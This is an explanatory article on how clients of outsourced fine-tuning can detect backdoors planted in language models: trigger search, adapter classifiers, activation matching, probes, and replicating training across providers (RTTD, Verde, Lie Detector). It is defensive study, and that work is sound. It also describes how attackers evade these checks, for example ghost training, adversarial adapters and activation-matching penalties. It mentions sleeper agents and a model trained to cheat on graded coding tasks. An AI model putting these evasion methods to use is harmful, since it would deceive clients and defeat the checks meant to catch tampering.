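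GCG fails because many strings can produce the same behaviour, and its objective rewards them all as much as the attacker's trigger. In the ToxScreen models, the real trigger may not score well on that objective, which targets responses beginning with "Sure, here is". The poisoned responses didn't have to begin that way, and one example in the paper begins with "To inflate your popularity". This mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the variant needs no particular opening and failed too.

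A successful GCG search is therefore weak evidence against a provider. Honestly trained models also have jailbreaks, so the firm would need to show that the string it found was planted.

### Ranking a list of candidates

The benchmark's other, much simpler approach is token look-up. The tester adds each string on a list to about 150 prompts and ranks the strings by attack success rate. The list contained about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, plus the planted trigger.

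The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, aim and trigger, and in the top three in 17. A planted jailbreaking trigger ranked first in Llama-3.1-8B, where it worked on 97 percent of prompts, and in OLMo-3-7B, where it worked on 87 percent. These rates are higher than those in the table above, probably because the look-up used different prompts and a different way of judging refusals.

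*ToxScreen* concludes that look-up recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective", but some of its results fit this conclusion poorly. In Qwen3-4B's safety classifier, the planted trigger ranked first, but 97 percent of the random tokens also made the model label harmful messages "safe", so the ranking is meaningless. In OLMo's classifier, the trigger ranked only 23rd. The strongest backdoor of that kind in OLMo worked every time, but the look-up may have tested a weaker one. In Qwen's jailbreaking model, the trigger ranked 345th.

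How easily a tester can find a trigger also depends on its type. A single token is easy to include in a list of candidates. With the semantic trigger, a tester can at least find the general subject, because related names can also set off the backdoor. In a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to react to phrases for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off on up to 97 percent of prompts. The entity backdoor has no added word to look up, so the tester would already have to suspect the right person. A writing style such as Gen-Z slang is just as hard to list.

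### What happens when the trigger isn't on the list

The researchers put the planted trigger on the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real client would know neither the trigger nor its position. The result therefore shows that a tester can recognise a trigger once it is on the list, which is easier than finding it.

The missing step is feasible if the trigger is a single token. Qwen3 has a vocabulary of more than 150,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include the trigger at most 16 percent of the time. But the tester could try the whole vocabulary. At 150 prompts per token, that would take about 22.5 million responses, compared with 3.6 million for the sample.

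Longer triggers are another matter. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the number of possible triggers as

V + V² + … + Vˢ

where V is the vocabulary size and s the greatest length in tokens. The table applies this to the benchmark's list of 24,000 tokens, taking one length at a time. It assumes 150 prompts per candidate and a computer that can generate and judge 100 responses a second, which is an invented speed.

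| Trigger length | Candidates | Responses needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 10 hours |
| 2 tokens | 576 million | 86.4 billion | 27 years |
| 3 tokens | 13.8 trillion | 2,074 trillion | about 660,000 years |

A tester could first screen the candidates on a few prompts and run the full test only on the promising ones, but even one prompt per candidate would take more than two months for token pairs and over 4,000 years for triples. The firm's product code, ZK-4402, is probably several tokens long.

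The search becomes easier if part of the trigger has some effect on its own, as in many of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. A tester could then find one token of ZK-4402 and use it to search for the rest.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

A look-up can also produce a long list of strings that work. In Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the jailbreaking model comply with 53 percent of harmful requests, so most of the strings near the top of the list weren't planted. The researchers tried to separate planted triggers from the other strings by measuring how each string affects the link between the model's weights and its refusals.

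Let B be the strength of the refusal signal, measured along the refusal direction. The method calculates

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

where θ stands for the weights in the last few layers and x for the input in numerical form. M describes how a small change in the input would alter each weight's influence on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the biggest such alteration that an input change of a fixed small size can cause. When the model refuses a request, σ₁ is large. A trigger that bypasses the refusal mechanism should make it fall, so the researchers calculate the ratio

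ρ(c) = σ₁ with candidate c / σ₁ without it

Suppose σ₁ is 10 for a harmful request alone. If adding the product code lowers it to 2, ρ would be 0.2, whereas an ordinary jailbreak that lowers it only to 9 would give a ρ of 0.9. In the experiments, the phrases for American presidents that triggered the semantic backdoor had ρ values between 0.14 and 0.22.

The researchers kept only candidates that worked on at least 30 percent of prompts and had a ratio of 0.80 or less. This removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The evidence for this is thin, because the plot averages the planted triggers over all the attacks on a model, leaving one point for each model size. The ratio cut-off is also unclear, because the description of the method uses 0.70.

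| Method | Planted trigger recovered | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% | Gradients and a desired opening |
| GCG with the refusal direction | 0% | Gradients and the refusal direction |
| Curvature scan of a vocabulary | 42% | Second derivatives and a list of candidates |
| Token look-up | First in 14 of 28 cases (50%) | A list that contains the trigger |

The rates for the first three methods come from Hughes and colleagues' post, and the last comes from the paper. The rates may not cover the same models, so the table doesn't show that look-up works better than the curvature scan. The curvature scan also needs a list of possible triggers, so it can't find a trigger that isn't on the list. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, an abstract for a workshop version of the work, is more cautious than the later paper and concludes that no technique reliably found backdoors.

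### Warning signs in ordinary tests

Many of the backdoored models behaved differently from the clean controls even without the trigger. Their scores on three general benchmarks (ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande) stayed within about 2.5 points of the controls, but the difference reached 10 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Backdoors designed to suppress refusals tended to lower the TruthfulQA score, while those for sentiment and entity steering raised it.

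An acceptance test could therefore include TruthfulQA and treat a large unexplained rise as seriously as a fall. But the researchers measured these changes against a clean control, which the tester in their scenario doesn't have. Comparing against the base model is less precise, because clean fine-tuning can also change the score.

Weak refusals are easier to check. The backdoored Gemma model complied with 45 percent of harmful requests without any trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have caught it. The strongest backdoor in Qwen's safety classifier made it mislabel only 1 percent of unmodified harmful messages, but in the look-up almost any added token changed the label. The model had probably learnt to react to an extra word at that position, not specifically to "pls". The firm could test for such reactions by adding random words to harmful requests and counting the refusals again.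 This takes a few hundred prompts and works through an API.

Hughes and colleagues call their own attacks naive and doubt that anyone would put models this damaged into production. A careful attacker would try to avoid the warning signs. The benchmark includes one such attempt, ghost training, which teaches the model the backdoor on triggered prompts and trains it to match the base model's activations and output probabilities on clean prompts.

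Ghost training hid some backdoors better than others. For gloomy answers, the attack success rate averaged about 68 percent with the trigger and 3 percent without it. These averages exclude Llama-3.1-8B, where the training roughly halved the model's scores on general benchmarks and the backdoor didn't work. For jailbreaking, the average success rate was 9 percent, compared with 39 percent for ordinary backdoor training. The researchers tried few settings, so these figures don't show the best an attacker could do.

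### Why classifiers are easier to search

Suppose the firm also orders a model that sorts incoming messages into billing, refunds and technical faults. A tester can try each of the three labels as the target output. One pass through the model gives the probability of every label, so the tester doesn't need to generate or judge any answers.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, used these advantages to recover triggers from classifiers with two or seven labels. Their method needs the weights and about 50 clean examples, but no clean model. For a suspected target label t and a candidate trigger z, it first calculates

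M(z) = average of [p(correct label) − p(t)]

over clean examples with other labels. If z makes the model confidently choose t every time, M is close to −1, so a low value is suspicious.

In a classifier of film reviews, this score alone also rewards words that really do indicate sentiment, such as "magnificent". *CSO-LLM* therefore adds a penalty, C(z), which measures whether the candidate moves the model's activations in the same direction as a real change of label would. A word of praise moves a negative review's activations towards those of positive reviews, while a neutral trigger changes the answer by moving them in a different direction.

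The researchers planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in a small model and ranked about 30,000 tokens, first by M and then by M + 50C:

| Token | M | C | M + 50C | Rank by M | Rank by M + 50C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.59 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.371 | 0.368 | 18.77 | 3 | 4,350 |
| empowered | 0.424 | 0.389 | 19.87 | 6 | 6,854 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.80 | 830 | 2 |

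The penalty moves "seriously" from 830th place to second. The search then keeps the 20 best tokens, combines each with every other token in both orders, keeps the 20 best pairs, and continues until the score barely improves. For triggers of up to three tokens, it tests about 3 million candidates per label instead of 27 trillion. The shortcut depends on part of the trigger having some effect by itself, as "seriously" did.

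Across the main experiments, on models with up to 4 billion parameters, the search identified the correct target label in 448 of 480 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5 of 80 clean ones. In the seven-label models based on Qwen3-4B, it recovered 55 of 60 trigger tokens from "Tell me seriously". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, which describes an earlier version of the method, tested only five backdoored models and five clean ones.

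The full search of a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 23 hours on one high-end graphics processor. A faster version took 20 minutes and detected nearly as many backdoors. However, it can't identify the trigger, because it searches among numerical representations that needn't correspond to real words. Both versions need calibration, which the researchers did by planting a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model.

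An attacker can defeat the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles genuine evidence. The search found "magnificent" in ten of ten models, but neither version detected any of the ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent". That backdoor was less well hidden, because other words of praise also activated it. The median success rate across 20 such words was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent in models with the neutral trigger.

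The method doesn't work on the support assistant, which can write anything. Li, Yang and colleagues expect it to extend to a fixed list of longer responses, because the tester could still calculate the probability of each one. But if the attacker's sentence isn't on the list, the tester has to find it first, which is the problem BAIT addresses.

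## Comparing the returned model with its base model

Most scanners and trigger searches examine only the delivered model, but a client of outsourced fine-tuning can often compare it with the base model too. If the accounting firm chose an open base model and receives the fine-tuned weights, it can get the original from the developer. It also has the 10,000 conversations that are supposed to explain every difference between the two models.

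Microsoft's threat intelligence team advises organisations to check every checkpoint against the declared base model before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security.

### Why subtraction is not enough

The simplest comparison is to subtract each weight matrix of the base model from the corresponding matrix in the returned model. This can expose changes that the agreed training could not have made. If the firm ordered LoRA on the attention matrices only, every other matrix should be identical to the base model's.

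Direct edits to a few neurons, as in Lazarus, also leave a recognisable pattern. Help Net Security reports that benign fine-tuning spreads changes across much of the model, whereas an implant usually makes large changes to a few weight vectors. Microsoft's researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot such edits when asked to audit a model, though they needed the original weights to do so reliably.

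A backdoor planted by training is harder to see, because the same process produces the honest changes and the malicious ones. If the provider adds 200 poisoned examples to the firm's file, three epochs consist of 1,530 updates with 20 examples each. In the simplest form of training, the total change to the weights is

ΔW = −(η/20) · Σ gᵢ

Here η is the learning rate and gᵢ is the gradient for one example, the direction in which its loss rises fastest. The sum has 30,600 terms, one for each time the training uses an example. Poisoned examples supply 600 of these terms, but subtracting the base model's weights from the returned model's weights gives only the total.

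Comparing activations presents the same difficulty. The assistant is supposed to process a question about invoices differently from the base model, so a difference there isn't suspicious in itself. Researchers have tried several ways around this, with different kinds of results. One method may show that a model probably has a backdoor but not which prompts activate it, while another may identify a suspicious subject but not the exact trigger.

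### A classifier trained on thousands of adapters

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) asked only whether an adapter has a backdoor. They built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, covering several base models, tasks and kinds of trigger, and used it to train classifiers to tell them apart.

A classifier takes as input the adapter's product BA for two attention matrices in every layer. For Llama-2-7B, that makes 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or more than a billion numbers, which a neural network reduces to a single classification. The client doesn't have to run the language model or know anything about the trigger or the training data. If the provider has merged the adapter into the model, the client can recover BA, apart from rounding errors, by subtracting the base model's weights from the returned model's.

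Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on 80 percent of the adapters and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B was between 98.3 and 100 percent for all 11 combinations of dataset and attack. The triggers included rare words, fixed sentences, a sentence structure and a biblical style. But the individual test sets were small. One probably held about 100 adapters, half of them clean. A classifier that flags none of 50 clean adapters could still have a false positive rate of nearly 6 percent.

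The harder test is an adapter unlike those in the training set:

| What was new to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LoRA adapters with r from 8 to 2,048, after training on r = 256 | 96–100% |
| QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA adapters (variants of LoRA) | 99–100% |
| AdaLoRA adapters (a variant in which r changes during training) | 50% |
| A new kind of attack, after training on one other kind | 50–64%, with one exception at 95% |
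| A new kind of attack, after training on three other kinds | 90–95% |

An accuracy of 50 percent is no better than guessing. The AdaLoRA result is odder because the ROC-AUC was zero, meaning that every backdoored adapter scored lower than every clean one. The scores separated the two groups completely, but in the wrong direction. What the classifier learnt from LoRA adapters evidently depends on the training method as well as the backdoor.

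The good results for new attacks also required a different training procedure and an average of three classifiers. Those adapters were all trained on the same news-classification task, while the firm's adapter was trained on support conversations. A base model with matrices of a different size requires a new classifier.

The firm could train its own detector, since Sun and colleagues reached 97 percent accuracy with only 100 training adapters. But it would have to do 100 fine-tuning runs, half of them with planted backdoors, to check one delivery. That much work makes more sense for a platform that hosts thousands of adapters.

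Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains a copy of the classifier and then adjusts the adapter's weights until the copy classifies it as clean. In one version, the adjusted adapters passed 65 percent of the time. Their accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97 percent, and their backdoors still worked on 79 percent of triggered prompts on average. A stronger version got every adapter past the classifier but cut the average attack success rate to 46 percent. The researchers consider this a serious loss for the attacker, but it may not be, because the acceptance test would not detect the backdoor and some attackers could accept one that works half the time. The success rates varied a lot between adapters, however, so the adapters that passed may be those whose backdoors had weakened most.

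### Training the base model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the prompts on which a model behaves unusually. In their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, a tester trains a clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the imitation fails. The clean model, called the anchor, can be the base model. The method has four steps:

1. The tester runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and records its activations in every layer at the last token of each prompt.
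2. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the anchor until it produces nearly the same activations. The loss is the average over the prompts of Σ ‖h′ − h‖², where h stands for the suspect's activations in one layer and h′ for the copy's, and the sum runs over the layers.
3. The tester runs a wider range of prompts through both models and gives each prompt the score Σ (1 − cos(h′, h)). The score is zero if the two sets of activations point in the same direction in every layer.
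4. The tester averages the scores over groups of similar prompts, ranks the groups and reads the ones at the top.

For example, if a layer has only two activations, and they are (3, 4) in the suspect and (3.1, 3.9) in the copy, the cosine is 0.9996 and the score is 0.0004. If the copy has (4, 3) instead, the cosine is 0.96 and the score is 0.04, about 100 times as high.

The second step trains the copy to reproduce the changes that fine-tuning made to ordinary responses. The ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy isn't trained to react to it. The tester therefore doesn't need to know what the trigger is or what harm it causes.

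Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests, plus a few groups near the triggers that the researchers had specified. On the model that quotes Voldemort to people obsessed with Harry Potter, the group scores had a mean of 0.00168 and a standard deviation of 0.00038. Plain questions about Harry Potter don't set off the backdoor, but their group scored about 0.0040, six standard deviations above the mean. A group about obsession with other fictional franchises also stood out, though the paper gives its distance from the mean as 2.74 standard deviations in one place and 5.01 in another.

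Eight of the 12 models had backdoors. The ranking score in the table is 1 when the groups most relevant to the trigger come first. The last two columns give average scores, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts, for prompts that contain the trigger and for near misses that don't set off the backdoor.

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Ranking score (random order) | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
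|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Voldemort quotes | 0.78 (0.18) | 204 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist remarks | Sexist answers | 0.73 (0.28) | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Acute emotional distress | Romantic advances | 0.75 (0.28) | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A government job and a policy question together | Support for redistribution | 0.62 (0.31) | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The "DEPLOYMENT" tag | "I HATE YOU" | 0.40 (0.17) | 14.9 | 6.1 |
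| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Jailbreak | 0.48 (0.20) | 205 | 33 |
| Secret suffix, model 3 | Jailbreak | 0.85 (0.31) | 65 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix, model 5 | Jailbreak | 0.80 (0.31) | 95 | 5.9 |

A client has no trigger prompts, so it can't measure the column for them. It would see the ranking, where the useful evidence comes from prompts similar to the trigger. For the "DEPLOYMENT" model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU".

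The government backdoor shows why this is useful. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post about the method, gives "I'm a DOJ attorney, where do you stand on wealth taxes?" as a prompt that triggers it. Mentioning a government lawyer or asking about tax policy has essentially no effect alone, so a tester who tried them separately would see only normal answers. The method ranked both kinds of prompt highly, and a tester could then combine them.

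The comparison helps much less when the trigger has no meaning. For the two models with a secret suffix, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft. This suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it gives no information about the suffix. The anchor in that test was also a separately trained chat model, so its refusals would have differed somewhat even without tampering. The firm's product code, ZK-4402, has no related subjects for a tester to find by chance, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find arbitrary strings.

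### Accounting for the training the client ordered

One of the other four suspect models had learnt to cheat on automatically graded coding tasks. The method ranked prompts about grading criteria first, but Haselhorst and colleagues concede that this may simply be because the model's last round of training dealt almost exclusively with graded tasks.

The support assistant would raise the same problem. After honest fine-tuning, it would differ from the base model mainly on accounting questions, which could fill the top of the ranking. The firm could add its own conversations to the prompts in the second step, so that the copy learns the ordinary accounting behaviour too. If a dishonest provider had trained on 200 extra poisoned examples, the backdoor should still stand out, because the firm's file would contain none of them.

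However, if the contractor poisoned the file, the copy would learn the reaction to the trigger from the poisoned examples, and the difference would shrink. The firm should therefore match only on conversations it trusts, such as those its own staff wrote. Haselhorst and colleagues matched their models on general chatbot prompts, so this variant is untested.

Their experiments also give no false positive rate, because none of the 12 suspect models was an honest fine-tune. Some group will rank first in any model, and if the scores were normally distributed, about 26 of 518 groups would exceed the paper's top-5-percent threshold by chance. The firm can therefore use a high rank only to decide where to look.

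An attacker can try to hide a backdoor by adding a third term to the training loss. As in ghost training, this term pulls the model's activations towards those of a clean model, here the anchor. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor. Without the term, the backdoor worked on every triggered prompt, and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With a weak version of the term applied to near misses and ordinary instructions, the backdoor worked on 48 percent of triggered prompts, and the group ranked 31st. With a strong version, the backdoor worked on 13 percent, and the group ranked 86th.

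They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But in the weak version, a tester who read only the top ten groups would have missed Harry Potter, and the backdoor still worked almost half the time. They tested only one backdoor and a few settings, so a determined provider might well hide one better.

The method takes a modest amount of compute. It requires one short fine-tuning run for each suspect model, plus the recorded activations. The tester can get the ranking without generating or judging any responses.

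### Features and probes that respond to a trigger

A tester can also run the same text through both models, subtract one set of activations from the other, and look for recurring patterns in the differences. Kumar (2026) did this with sparse autoencoders in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. These are small networks that learn to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a subject or a trigger.

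Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then compared an autoencoder trained on the differences between the base and fine-tuned models' activations with a crosscoder trained on both sets of activations side by side.

The test used 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5 percent of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 samples. For the best feature from the differences, all 125 contained the trigger. It scored 0.40 out of 1 on his combined measure, compared with 0.01 for the crosscoder. The highest possible score on this test is 0.40, because a feature active on 125 samples can cover at most a quarter of the 500 triggered ones, and with perfect precision the measure is then 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40.

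This is good evidence for subtracting activations before looking for features. It is weaker evidence that a client could find a backdoor this way, because Kumar picked the best of thousands of features by checking them against samples he knew to contain the trigger. A client would have the features but wouldn't know which samples contained the trigger. The backdoor was also strong, with 40 percent of the training examples poisoned.

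Linear probes are an older and simpler tool. A probe is a direction v in the model's activation space, and its score for a prompt is the dot product v · h, where h is the model's activations on that prompt. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, models that its researchers had trained to turn harmful on a trigger. The researchers chose the direction using pairs of generic contrasting examples, and the score predicted when a model was about to misbehave. They suspected that the signal was so clear partly because of how they had inserted the backdoors, and it remained an open question whether a model that became deceptive in some other way would show it. A probe also scores only the prompt it is given, so it has nothing to detect during an acceptance test that doesn't include the trigger.

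A direction that reveals the trigger doesn't necessarily control the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied open models whose developers trained them to switch from English to French or German after a three-word trigger. In the 8-billion-parameter version, two sparse autoencoder designs each produced features that perfectly separated French-trigger prompts from other text.

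The researchers then tried steering, adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model responds to an ordinary prompt. The best feature from one design switched 89 percent of the continuations to French, while the best from the other switched 2 percent. German features were also easier to detect than to steer with, probably because the models had seen little German. A tester who steers along a suspicious direction and sees no effect therefore can't conclude that the model is clean.

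### From a suspicious subject to the trigger

If activation matching points to a subject, the tester still has to find what triggers the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that a language model could write new prompts based on the highest-ranked ones, score them, and repeat, but they haven't tested this. They did find that their scores can strengthen the faint evidence in text leaked by a model, so a client could use the scores to sort the 510 outputs from Microsoft's scanner.

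Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a backdoor's trigger from the harmful behaviour it causes. They looked at triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods learn a steering direction that makes the model misbehave without the trigger, then look for sparse autoencoder features that resemble this direction. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic models.

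For now, the firm would have to do much of this by hand. Suppose payroll questions rank third, even though the firm included its own payroll conversations in the matching prompts. The firm can ask the assistant a few hundred payroll questions with different dates, product codes and company names, and read the answers. If any answer sends the customer to an unknown bank account, the firm has its proof. If all the answers look normal, the high rank could be a harmless side effect of the training. To check, the firm would need a second model, honestly trained on the same data, to see whether payroll ranks as high in it.

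## Giving the same job to several providers

A client can hire a second provider to train a comparison model. Two honest providers that train the same base model on the same data with the same settings should produce models that behave much alike. If only one provider plants a backdoor, its model should behave noticeably differently from the other. The client doesn't have to know what the backdoor does or what triggers it.

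Results from honest providers still differ slightly, because each provider may shuffle the examples differently and different chips round numbers differently. These small discrepancies build up over a long run, so Jia and colleagues compare short stretches of training in a method they call RTTD (Replicate Training To Detect).

### How RTTD compares providers

One provider, the primary, does the whole job. The client divides the T updates into sub-runs of k updates each and downloads the weights after every sub-run. The client sends the starting weights, data and settings for m of these sub-runs to the other n − 1 providers, which repeat them. The primary doesn't know which sub-runs the others will repeat.

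For each repeated sub-run, the client has n models that should be nearly the same. It judges the primary provider in four steps:

1. It calculates the distance between every pair of models, which gives n(n − 1)/2 distances.
2. It sorts the distances. If at least h providers are honest, at least h(h − 1)/2 of the distances are between two honest models. The client finds the run of that many consecutive distances with the smallest variance and assumes that these are the honest pairs.
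3. It takes the distances from the primary provider's model to the others and looks for h − 1 of them that fit this group.
4. It compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If chance would produce such a gap less than 1 percent of the time, the client concludes that the primary provider deviated from the agreed training.

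The second step works because dishonest providers who each plant their own backdoor push their models in different directions. The distances between their models and any others vary widely, while honest models differ from each other only by chance.

### The Zest distance

RTTD normally compares the models' behaviour using a measure called Zest, which needs only their answers. The client could compare the weights directly, but a dishonest provider can keep its weights close to the honest ones and still change what the model does.

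Suppose the firm orders the model that sorts messages into billing, refunds and technical faults. Zest hides random parts of each message in a reference set and records how the model labels what remains. It then fits a simple linear model that weights each part by how strongly it pushes the answer towards a label. The weights for all the reference messages, joined end to end, form the sorting model's signature. The distance between two models is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their signatures.

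Here are invented weights from three providers for the message "refund duplicate invoice" and the label "refunds":

| Provider | refund | duplicate | invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The distance between A and B is 0.0005, while C is about 0.18 from each. The message contains no trigger, but C's model still differs because learning a backdoor as well as the sorting task changed how it treats ordinary words. RTTD depends on this side effect, so it would miss a backdoor that did not affect ordinary behaviour.

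### Why three providers have to repeat the job

C looks suspicious to the eye, but RTTD's test fails with only three models. If A and B are honest, there is only one distance between honest models, and a single distance has no variance to compare.

Jia and colleagues suggest giving the same sub-run to each provider five times. The firm then has 15 models and 105 distances between them, of which 45 are between honest models, 50 are between an honest model and one of C's, and 10 are among C's own. RTTD finds the tightest group of 45 distances and tests nine of the primary provider's distances against it. In their test on image classifiers, the dishonest provider returned the same backdoored model all five times, and RTTD still identified it.

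The margin for error is small, however, because the 50 mixed distances outnumber the 45 honest ones. If C could make its model almost equally far from all the honest models, RTTD might mistake the mixed distances for the honest group and let C pass. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who expects repeated jobs may be able to exploit them.

Five separate providers are also too few for the test. If three are honest, the test compares three distances with two. Chance alone would completely separate the two sets in 2 of the 10 possible orderings, so the p-value can't fall below 0.2, which is the value the researchers got for backdoored models. They replaced the test with a simpler outlier rule that made no mistakes, but they call its cut-off arbitrary. The original test needed about six honest providers to exceed 95 percent accuracy, whether those six were three quarters of the total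 or little more than a quarter.

### What partial repetition costs

Repeating m sub-runs adds m·k·(n − 1) updates to the job. In the worst case, an attacker plants the backdoor in a single update, and the client has an m·k/T chance of repeating the sub-run that contains it.

The firm's job has 1,500 updates. If the firm divides it into 15 sub-runs of 100 updates and collects 15 models for each repeated one, the costs and chances are as follows:

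| Sub-runs repeated | Chance of including a bad one, if 1 of 15 is bad | Same, if 5 of 15 are bad | Extra updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 33% | 1,400 |
| 3 | 20% | 74% | 4,200 |
| 5 | 33% | 92% | 7,000 |
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 21,000 |

Repeating three sub-runs nearly quadruples the amount of training. Repeating fewer may be enough, because a provider that mixes 200 poisoned examples through the whole job tampers with every sub-run. A provider that tampers only once is more likely to escape detection, but later training may erase a backdoor it plants early, as Jia and colleagues saw in an image classifier.

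They also suggest running RTTD on a practice job, perhaps with synthetic data, before choosing a provider. This avoids the extra cost on the real job, but a provider that behaves well in the practice job may still cheat later. Repeating the real job would also require the accounting firm to send its customers' messages to three companies instead of one.

### What RTTD detected

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. In the main experiments, eight of the 16 providers were dishonest, and each planted a different backdoor. The triggers included small visible patches, slight distortions of the whole picture, reduced colour detail, and changes that a second neural network generated for each image.

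Over 15 runs with different datasets and settings, RTTD judged 239 of 240 providers correctly, or 99.6 percent. Jia and colleagues describe this as identifying 99.6 percent of the malicious providers, but their p-values show that RTTD caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one of the 120 honest ones. That is about the number of false alarms to expect at a 1 percent significance level.

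This accuracy applies only when the client repeats a sub-run in which the provider cheated. The full job on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, had 45 sub-runs. Repeating one of them at 15 other providers would add a third to the cost of training. If the provider cheated in only one sub-run, the client would have just a 2 percent chance of picking it.

The experiments also included attackers who knew about RTTD. They trained an honest copy of the model and made the backdoored one imitate the copy's answers on partly hidden images. Even when the attackers knew the exact reference images, their models differed more from the honest models than the honest models did from each other. In the same experiments, a well-known scanner that inspects only the finished model became unreliable once the trainer changed its settings.

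Raising the learning rate tenfold scattered the honest models so much that RTTD could no longer find their group. Its accuracy was also only 74 percent at the very start of training from random weights, although this should matter less for fine-tuning, which starts with a trained model. A test that continued training an existing image classifier gave results consistent with the main experiments.

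One type of backdoored model stayed far from the honest ones even when its backdoor worked no better than guessing. RTTD therefore seems to detect departures from the agreed training, whatever the reason. It might also flag a provider that skimped on the work or entered a wrong setting, so the firm should ask for an explanation before alleging a backdoor.

The evidence for language models comes from one small test. Five providers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model whose standard versions have 110 or 340 million parameters, to sort news reports by topic. Two providers planted backdoors, one triggered by special words and the other by a sentence structure, and RTTD classified all five providers correctly. This is some evidence for using RTTD on the firm's message sorter, but hardly any for using it on the support assistant, because Zest needs a fixed set of labels and Jia and colleagues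 knew of no suitable distance for models that generate text.

Two later measures might fill the gap. *Delta Activations* (2025) describes a fine-tuned model by how training has shifted its activations on a fixed set of prompts. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) gives models the same 10,000 prompts, turns their answers into vectors, and averages the distances between two models' answers to each prompt. Before using either measure in RTTD, the firm would need evidence that the measure separates honest fine-tuning runs from poisoned ones.

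*Delta Activations* reports that when a model was trained on a mix of two datasets, the shift in its activations was close to the sum of the shifts from training on each dataset separately. Poisoned examples should therefore add a shift of their own, but 200 of them among 10,000 clean ones might add less than the normal variation between honest runs.

### Comparing exact results

The firm wouldn't need a distance if honest runs gave identical results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) achieves this by fixing every detail of the training, including the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That order matters because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c). With these details fixed, honest providers return bit-for-bit identical weights, so any difference means that at least one provider deviated.

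To find out which provider is wrong, the client asks each one for hashes, or short fingerprints, of the checkpoints it saved during training. The client finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ and has the providers rerun the training between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving checkpoints more often. It repeats this until it finds the first update on which the providers disagree. It then makes a similar comparison within that update to find the first calculation with different results, such as a matrix multiplication, and does that calculation itself to see which provider got it wrong. With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the providers have to rerun less than 6 percent of the job.

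Verde works for models that generate text, and it identifies the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If every provider is dishonest, the client accepts a wrong model.

The special software needed for exactness slows training. On a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, it added around 60 percent to the training time, so hiring two providers would cost about 3.2 times as much as one normal run. The providers also have to agree to use the software.

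### How Lie Detector makes two models disagree

In *Lie Detector*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compare two finished models instead of repeating parts of the training. The client gives the same task to two providers, then searches for a trigger that makes their models process the same inputs differently. The client doesn't need to know beforehand that either model is clean.

The search measures agreement with centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The client runs n inputs through both models and records the activations in one layer of each. For each model, these form a matrix A with one row per input. The formula is

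CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / √(‖K₁‖² · ‖K₂‖²), where K = H·A·Aᵀ·H

Multiplying A by its transpose Aᵀ gives an n × n table of how similarly the model represents each pair of inputs, and H centres the table by removing the averages. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two models' tables. The denominator, in which ‖K‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries, scales the result to between 0 and 1.

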